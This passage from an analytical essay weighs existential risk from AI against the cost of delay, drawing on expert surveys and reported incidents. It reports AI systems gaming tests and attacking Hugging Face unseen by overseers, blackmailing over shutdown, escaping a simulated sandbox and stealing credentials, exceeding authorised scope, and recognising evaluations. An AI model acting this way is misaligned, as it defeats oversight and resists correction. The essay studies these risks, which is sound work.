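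These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies, have cast some doubt on this. *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts the preference for changing dark energy at roughly 3 to 4 sigma, below the 5 that physicists usually require to claim a discovery. The apparent change could also result from matter being unevenly distributed. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in uneven universes with constant dark energy, and one of them saw something consistent with DESI's result.

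If dark energy faded enough to end the acceleration permanently, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies we could reach, and even less reason to hurry. But *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) also examined a model in which the universe may eventually collapse. If that model is right, the data favoured that kind of future at 93.8 percent.

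### Grabby aliens

Some people think a better reason for haste is that other civilisations might take the galaxies first. The economist Robin Hanson, with Martin and other colleagues, models what they call "grabby" aliens in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). The researchers assume that these aliens all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until other grabby civilisations displace them.

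The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Suppose life has to get through n very unlikely steps before it can build a civilisation. The chance that it finishes within time T is then proportional to T^n. With the model's middle estimate of six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson proposes that grabby aliens will have filled the universe by then, leaving no room for latecomers.

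Hanson and colleagues fit the model to when humans appeared, the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. They estimate that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, far fewer than Ord's 20 billion.

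The starting puzzle depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being habitable. If most are uninhabitable, humans may not be early. Hanson and colleagues answer that this holds only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's, and that it might also arise on ocean worlds. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises another doubt, arguing that machines might expand without leaving signs visible from afar. In that case, not seeing aliens would be much weaker evidence about how fast they spread or whether they are coming.

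Armstrong and Sandberg explain why such rivals might make it seem prudent to expand quickly. Each civilisation might be happy to leave the universe empty but fear that another would seize it and use its resources against them. Since launching probes takes few resources, each would feel safer going first.

But even if all this is right, it gives us little reason to hurry on a human timescale. If two civilisations expand at the same speed and one starts late, the border between them shifts toward the late one by half the distance it could have covered during the delay. If we would meet another civilisation in 200 million years, waiting a thousand years to launch would shrink our territory by less than one part in 100,000.

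## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

The size of the possible future seems at first like a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to count the lives that the stars' unused energy could support. By one estimate, computers built around a single star could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds at once, and the 10^13 stars of our local supercluster could run 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, each second of delay in using this energy means about 10^29 fewer lives.

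Readers who doubt that a computer could hold a person can use his lower figure, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay still means more than 10^13 fewer lives. By this count, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could.

Extinction would lose the whole future, while delaying space settlement would lose only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He gives no derivation, but a simple one reaches the same figure. If the future is worth the same amount in each of a billion years, then reducing the risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that value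 on average, or 10 million years' worth. Ord's figure for the galaxies lost to delay would justify a longer wait, about 50 million years.

By Bostrom's reasoning, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by as little as one part in 20 million. He therefore tells utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, to follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His title, "Astronomical Waste", refers to the cost of delay, but many people now use the phrase to mean the loss of the whole future, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes.

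### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that a happy life counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. Suppose extra lives added nothing after the first trillion. At today's birth rate, people who never left Earth would reach that number in less than ten thousand years, and settling other galaxies would add no further value. Extinction would still be a great loss, but not an astronomical one. Bostrom replies that the argument needs only a significant part of what we value to add up. For example, the value of variety might level off as the population grew, while the value of happiness kept growing.

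The argument also depends on the impersonal view, which counts future people as well as living ones. If only living people count, extinction would shorten each life by about 40 years on average, a harm Bostrom considers comparable to world poverty and disease. He adds that some people alive today might survive long enough to share in the wealth available in space, and thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. Someone who counts only the living would then have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before they can share in that wealth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's recent case for accepting risk, works out this trade-off, developing an idea from his earlier case for safety.

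Discounting the future would change the answer. If we valued each year 1 percent less than the year before, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Bostrom says that his conclusion would hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. The usual objection to discounting lives is that it makes a person's importance depend on when they live. At 1 percent a year, one death today would matter as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now.

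A constant yearly risk of extinction has much the same effect as a discount rate. If that risk were 0.1 percent, civilisation could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and reducing immediate extinction risk by one percentage point would justify about ten years of delay. The argument for very long delays therefore depends on the yearly risk eventually falling close to zero, and nobody knows whether it will.

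### A case that needs no vast future

People who distrust numbers like 10^29 can still put preventing catastrophe first. More than 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent about 80 million deaths on average. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths, about 62 million a year, on the day it arrived, cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of about a year and a quarter.

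This supports a far shorter delay than Bostrom's 2003 argument, and only if the delay reduces the risk. But few people care only about how long they and their contemporaries live. Parents want their grandchildren to have lives of their own, and scientists and composers usually hope that somebody will be around to use their work. Extinction would defeat these hopes even if humanity never left Earth.

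### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is a rule in environmental law for acting before the evidence is complete. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, scientists, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would let a government regulate before anyone had proved the technology dangerous, while the Wingspread version would require developers to show that superintelligence was safe before they built it.

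*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) agrees that regulators need not wait for certainty, but argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. Sunstein's examples include nuclear power and drug approval, but the objection fits AI well. A developer cannot prove that superintelligence is safe, nor can a government prove that banning it is safe, since people might die of diseases it could have cured.

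Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and many believe that nature is benign. Deaths from old age are natural and familiar, so people may give them too little weight compared with deaths caused by a machine, which would help Bostrom's case for an early launch. But not all of these biases favour caution. People also judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction, so they may underestimate that risk.

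The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as an alternative. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, counts the losses caused by restrictions as fully as the harm caused by a technology, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. More argues that people often learn about dangers only by acting, as when doctors discovered some blood groups through transfusions. When a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, American regulators reacted so strongly, in his view, that they set the whole field back by years, when they could have insisted on better safeguards and informed consent without halting other work.

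Max More's proactionary principle relies on trial and error, which works only if someone survives to learn from the error. Doctors who learned from a bad transfusion, for example, were still alive to treat the next patient. More is probably right about most technologies, but his principle is a poor guide to the small class of experiments that could kill everyone.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend precaution by limiting when it applies. His version uses the maximin rule, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this would be absurd, because it ignores probability and would stop anyone from crossing a road. Gardiner therefore applies it only when we have no reliable probabilities, when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and when we care little about gains beyond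 what the cautious option secures. The threat must also be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who writes about climate uncertainty, finds that scholars seem to agree on this last condition even when they disagree about much else in the precautionary principle.

Superintelligence plausibly meets most of the conditions for applying Gardiner's principle. Experts' estimates of the danger differ too much to be reliable, and extinction is clearly unacceptable. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet, and it divides people in the same way as the choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views. Someone who counts future generations loses almost nothing by waiting fifty years, but an 80-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing may lose everything he stood to gain. Gardiner's principle therefore supports caution only for the first person.

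*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better. That may be true of precaution in general, but we still need to ask who would lose from a particular delay, and what they would lose.

Even Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends extra precautions against worst-case outcomes, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits much later. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he thinks they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

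### The value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose a new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Launching it would bring 100 units of benefit if it is safe and 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting would reveal whether it is safe but lose 5 percent of the benefit.

| Choice | Result if safe (chance 0.9) | Result if dangerous (chance 0.1) | Expected value |
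|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 95 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching now has an expected loss of 10, even though it would probably go well. Waiting has an expected gain of 85.5 (0.9 × 95), because nobody launches the system if it turns out to be dangerous. With these payoffs, waiting is better than launching whenever the chance of danger is above about half a percent, so a person can consider disaster very unlikely and still have good reason to wait.

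Maximin ranks a temporary delay and a permanent ban equally in this example, since the worst result of each is 0. Under minimax regret, another cautious rule, we minimise the largest gap between what we get and what we could have had. Waiting could leave us 5 worse off than the best choice, and never launching could leave us 100 worse off, so this rule favours waiting. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) classes both rules as conservative. Minimax regret fits this case better because it counts a missed benefit as a loss.

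The value of a delay depends on the research done during it. The example favors waiting because it assumes that researchers will find out for certain whether a system is dangerous. Suppose they instead develop a test that passes every safe system but catches only half of the dangerous ones. The chance of launching a dangerous system is then 5 percent, and the value of waiting falls to 35.5. If the test catches only one dangerous system in ten, launching a system that passes has an expected loss of 4.5, so it would be better not to launch.

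Waiting also gives a rival time to launch. If there is a 50% chance that a rival launches the same system untested, waiting is worth 0.5 × 85.5 + 0.5 × (−10), or about 38. That is still better than launching now, but the calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival would use the system to dominate everyone else.

Never launching gives up the whole 85.5. If advanced AI is the only way to reach most of what the future could hold, a permanent halt would count as an existential catastrophe, although nobody would die. But people can later repeal a ban, unless the government enforcing it has become impossible to remove. A halt is therefore easier to correct than extinction, which gives its supporters a reason to say how it would end.

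### Misalignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far greater than 10 percent. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how developers make AI systems. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, instead of writing the system's rules themselves, and nobody fully understands the result. Few people dispute this, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares training to growing something instead of building it. Researchers at Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of patterns inside its Claude models that correspond to human concepts, but they are still far from fully explaining why a model acts as it does.

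Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks will make it pursue goals stubbornly, because a system that gets round obstacles scores better than one that gives up. OpenAI's agents behaved much as one would expect from this argument when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The goals are also unlikely to be the ones the trainers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might acquire a goal that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

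Some experiments support this part of the argument. According to Amodei, Anthropic once trained Claude in environments where it could cheat, but told it not to. Claude cheated and then became destructive in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that it had come to see itself as a "bad person". The problem went away when Anthropic told the model that cheating was allowed. In another experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and models from other major companies often did the same.

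Critics call such experiments a form of entrapment. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. The results show that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not that a model will keep pursuing one unwanted goal in every situation, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires.

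They argue that almost any goal would bring a superintelligence into conflict with us, even if it didn't hate people. More energy and materials would help it get more of whatever it wanted, and people might try to switch it off. Amodei finds this step the least convincing in arguments of this kind. He thinks they rest on the mistaken assumption that an AI pursues a single narrow goal by the most efficient means. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and he believes that later training mostly selects among the human-like characters they picked up from it. A system with the character of a decent person might not want to seize power, even when power would be useful.

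This is a serious objection, though it is based on current models. Training a system for months on tasks where only results count might weaken the character it learned from books. Amodei also accepts a more modest version of the argument, which is that some of the strange behaviour training produces will be persistent and some will be destructive, so a very capable system that we control poorly could be an existential danger even without seeking power. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals.

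Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, much as a weak chess player loses to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. Amodei largely agrees that AI would have the means to win. He asks readers to imagine his "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027 with a population of 50 million, and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It could hire people or take control of existing robots, so its lack of a body would not protect us for long. Other AI systems might not stop it, because companies train their models in similar ways, so many of them could have the same fault.

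The last step in the argument is that we get only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Their method must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Tests before release may give false comfort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic was testing it. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse.

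The conclusion that everyone would almost certainly die requires all of these steps to hold with high confidence, and the step from strange goals to lethal conflict can reasonably be doubted. Putting catastrophe first requires much less confidence. In the example above, half a percent was enough to justify waiting. Amodei says misalignment is not inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but he still thinks the risk justifies significant sacrifices.

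### Weapons and the seizure of power

Amodei's warnings about the other dangers are more credible because he also expects AI to cure most diseases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei thinks the odds of success are good if people act carefully.

Today, people with the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to, since they tend to have long training, good careers and much to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give this skill to people who do want to kill. If ten million people had such help, and each had a one in a hundred million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, there would be an average of one attempt every ten years.

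Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in some relevant areas. The company added a filter that blocks dangerous answers, which accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Other defences have gaps. In one MIT study, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied genetic material from the 1918 flu. Amodei admits that killers may lack the patience for a months-long project, but he does not want to rely on that.

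Humanity would recover from an attack that killed millions, but it might not survive "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. The enzymes that break down living matter might not work on these organisms, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. A 2024 scientific report estimated that mirror bacteria could be created within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that a powerful AI could shorten that time.

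Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about someone using AI to seize power. A government might use swarms of armed drones against its opponents, read all its citizens' messages to find dissenters, and assign each citizen a persuasive AI companion. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own. In a democracy, he mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

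Nuclear weapons might deter a country from using advanced AI to conquer others. Amodei doubts that this deterrent is reliable, because a powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A balance of power between several countries with advanced AI would not protect their citizens either, since each government could still oppress its own people. Such regimes might last a very long time, but nobody can show that they would last forever, and past empires also looked permanent to the people living in them.

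### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future gradually, without a coup or an AI rebellion. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Businesses would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper, and officials would rely on AI advice because it was better. A company or country that refused would fall behind. Each decision might be sensible, yet people would end up with little influence over the institutions that govern their lives.

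Governments now have a reason to listen to their citizens, because they depend on them to pay taxes, run the economy and serve in the army. Amodei fears that democracy would stop working if citizens lost this economic leverage. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American output in the Gilded Age, and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, already exceeded that share of today's economy. If AI made a few people far richer, they could control policy while elections continued.

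Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when governments need little from their citizens. Many of these governments give their citizens little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before citizens lose some of their leverage. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers and soldiers, while a fully automated state would not need its citizens at all.

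Gradual disempowerment is harder to guard against than a sudden disaster because there may never be an obvious moment to stop. But it leaves more chances to change course, at least while voters can still tax the owners of the machines or insist that humans make certain decisions.

Guarding against one of these dangers can increase another. Building AI slowly gives researchers more time to prevent misalignment, but it could let an authoritarian state get ahead. Watching everyone closely enough to stop someone from making a plague at home could create the kind of state that Amodei fears. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and hoped instead to deny China advanced chips so that democracies could take a little more care. By September he was asking for AI development to be paced. Sunstein's objection therefore also applies among people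 who put catastrophic risk first, because they still have to decide which catastrophe to risk to avoid another.

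## How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe

No one knows how likely each of these dangers is, which makes it harder to choose between them. The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

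The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because some researchers gave very high figures. About a quarter answered 1 percent or less, and about another quarter answered 25 percent or more.

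Hanania, a political commentator, argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that such a spread means the field "can't agree on anything", so outsiders have no consensus to rely on. He is right that the researchers don't agree on the size of the risk. But about three quarters of them answered 1 percent or more, which is above the half percent at which waiting became worthwhile in the earlier example of a possibly dangerous system. Someone who accepted the payoffs in that example would have reason to wait whichever of those researchers was right.

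Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate the field's concern. About half of those who answered, some 760 people, put the risk at 10 percent or more. They represent 4 percent of the addresses on the list. The survey may also understate concern, because AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at those companies.

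Few researchers seem to worry mainly about extinction. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer, Portfolio reports. The two results are compatible, since people can take a risk seriously while worrying more about something else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68 percent of whom thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

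### Forecasts with dates and death tolls

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting near-term events, spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The two groups still disagreed widely about AI. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12 percent, and the superforecasters' was about 2 percent.

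The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The experts considered two possible worlds: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Median answer |
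|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
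| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 70% |

Much of the range from 0.38 to 70 percent exists because the estimates are for different outcomes. Headlines about "catastrophic" risk often don't specify the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The survey's definition of catastrophic harm included a loss of $100 billion, which is as much as a bad hurricane can cost.

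Death tolls also don't measure lock-in. The institute's experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That is a serious risk, though an authoritarian government is not necessarily permanent.

Some people at AI companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about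 50 percent but gave no date.

Hazard rates make such figures easier to compare. Ten percent in ten years is about 1 percent a year, and 70 percent in three years is about 40 percent a year. Even if progress is rapid, the estimate from the institute's experts implies an average of only about 0.14 percent a year until 2100, for a disaster that most people might survive. Irving's figure can't be converted to a yearly rate because it has no date.

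The people who gave these higher figures know the technology well, but the public tends to hear from those who are most alarmed. Irving was one of 12 current and former AI company employees interviewed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found them through its own contacts. Palisade admits that they are unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

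### Why the wording changes the answers

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of about 10 percent or more when asked about extinction or disempowerment by name, depending on the version of the question. Another question asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Only 38 percent gave the worst category at least 10 percent, according to a passage quoted by IFLScience. Seeing good outcomes listed beside bad ones may have reminded respondents to assign some probability to the good ones.

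The median estimate was 5 percent both among researchers asked about the next 100 years and among those given no time limit. The second figure should be at least a little higher unless all the danger falls within those 100 years. Many people may have picked a round number to express "unlikely but worth worrying about" rather than calculated one.

The effect is larger for questions about timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the median researcher expected a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years,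 and the organisers could not fully explain it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. This may well raise the answers, because someone who has never thought about a danger will hesitate to write zero once a researcher asks about it. But this effect cannot explain why the median answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, since the question stayed the same.

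Survey answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Asking language models instead of people doesn't help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, but they had probably learned their answers partly from published surveys of experts.

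Some polls ask people to describe the risk in words rather than estimate a probability. In September 2026, 17 percent of 2,100 American adults called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. In October, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 percent found this very plausible and 33 percent somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These polls are recent enough to capture reactions to the summer's incidents, but a "moderate" risk might mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another.

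### What we can check

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened, and no one could check the forecasts afterwards if it did. Survival would not tell us much about who was right either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, and the century passes safely. The first gave survival a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so the result favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Unlike weather forecasters, who can learn from thousands of days, these two would have only one result to learn from.

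We can check forecasts of AI progress, and recent ones have often underestimated its speed. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. AI Impacts' respondents have also kept moving their dates earlier. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061, and in December 2024 they gave 2042.

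Older forecasts often erred in the opposite direction, so forecasters are not always too cautious about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews research finding that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though the data are limited. The 2024 forecast of 18 years falls within that range.

The experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow, because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. So if progress turns out faster than they expect, by their own reasoning they are underestimating the danger. But someone who forecasts AI progress accurately may not be accurate about catastrophe. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and how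 much they worried about extinction.

### What AI systems have done

At OpenAI's invitation, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to game it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*.

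Experiments have produced related behaviour. Anthropic trained one model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its rewards. In later security tests, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was a controlled experiment and does not show that today's models could escape into the real world.

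In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that the problem persisted after the July attack, but also that a company can detect it and hold back a valuable product.

Good test results are weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. Bad results can also be misleading, since a model might do something destructive in a simulation because it realises that nothing there is real. The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss on those grounds because the company and its computers were real.

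Some evidence is also encouraging. In an August 2026 study, AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If such methods work widely, faster AI progress could also speed up the search for safeguards. But someone has to notice a failure before assigning an AI to fix it, and the most important failures may be ones a model hides.

Hubinger says that the risk from today's models is low, so his estimate of more than 10 percent is almost entirely about models that nobody has built yet. A risk assessment of a current model, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5, cannot confirm or refute his estimate.

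A long run of safe releases could not refute the pessimistic view. If 300 similar systems caused no catastrophe, we could be about 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe from each system was below 1 percent. But that estimate applies to the next system only if it resembles the previous 300, and pessimists fear a system much more capable than any of them.

### How an optimist and a pessimist read the same attack

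An optimist can point out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a better score, not power, and that they did little damage. OpenAI stopped them, and outside investigators published their findings by the end of August. The optimist sees this as how engineers normally make a new technology safer. A pessimist will point out that hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked for, without the knowledge of the people in charge. A more capable group might have hidden the evidence or copied itself elsewhere before anyone looked.

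Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where they disagree. Suppose both start with a 10 percent estimate of an existential catastrophe. The pessimist thinks an incident like this was 90 percent likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30 percent likely if it is not. For him, the incident triples the odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises his estimate to 25 percent. The optimist thinks that careless testing made such an incident 90 percent likely either way, so his estimate stays at 10 percent.

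The optimist's reasoning is consistent only if he would have said the same thing before the attack. If he had predicted that trained models would stay within their limits, he cannot claim afterwards that the attack fits his view just as well. Likewise, the pessimist should lower his estimate of the risk when a model he expected to misbehave does not.

A computer break-in could lead to human extinction only through several further steps, including the lethal conflict that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks we are "very far away" from extinction by this route and worries more about an escaped virus (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity*). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers,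 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

One much-discussed route to catastrophe is a synthetic plague. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could trick someone into building a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making one requires getting the sequence, temperature and order exactly right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Tricking a human would not remove these obstacles, because the human would face them too. But Xing's argument is strongest against an AI that gets only one attempt, and an AI might arrange many over time.

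Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom cannot be proved or disproved. Nobody can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to that outcome, such as whether a model resists being switched off or can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. Pessimists' predictions would be easier to judge if they said in advance which results would make them less worried.

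Smaller disasters may also provide evidence. The institute's experts see a 62 percent chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. If this happens, they think it is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies about a 31 percent chance by then. Some forecasters expect such events to prompt governments to act before anything kills a tenth of humanity. These warnings could help with cyberattacks and faulty infrastructure, which can do harm on any scale, but would help less against a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

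## How much economic growth AI could bring, and who would share in it

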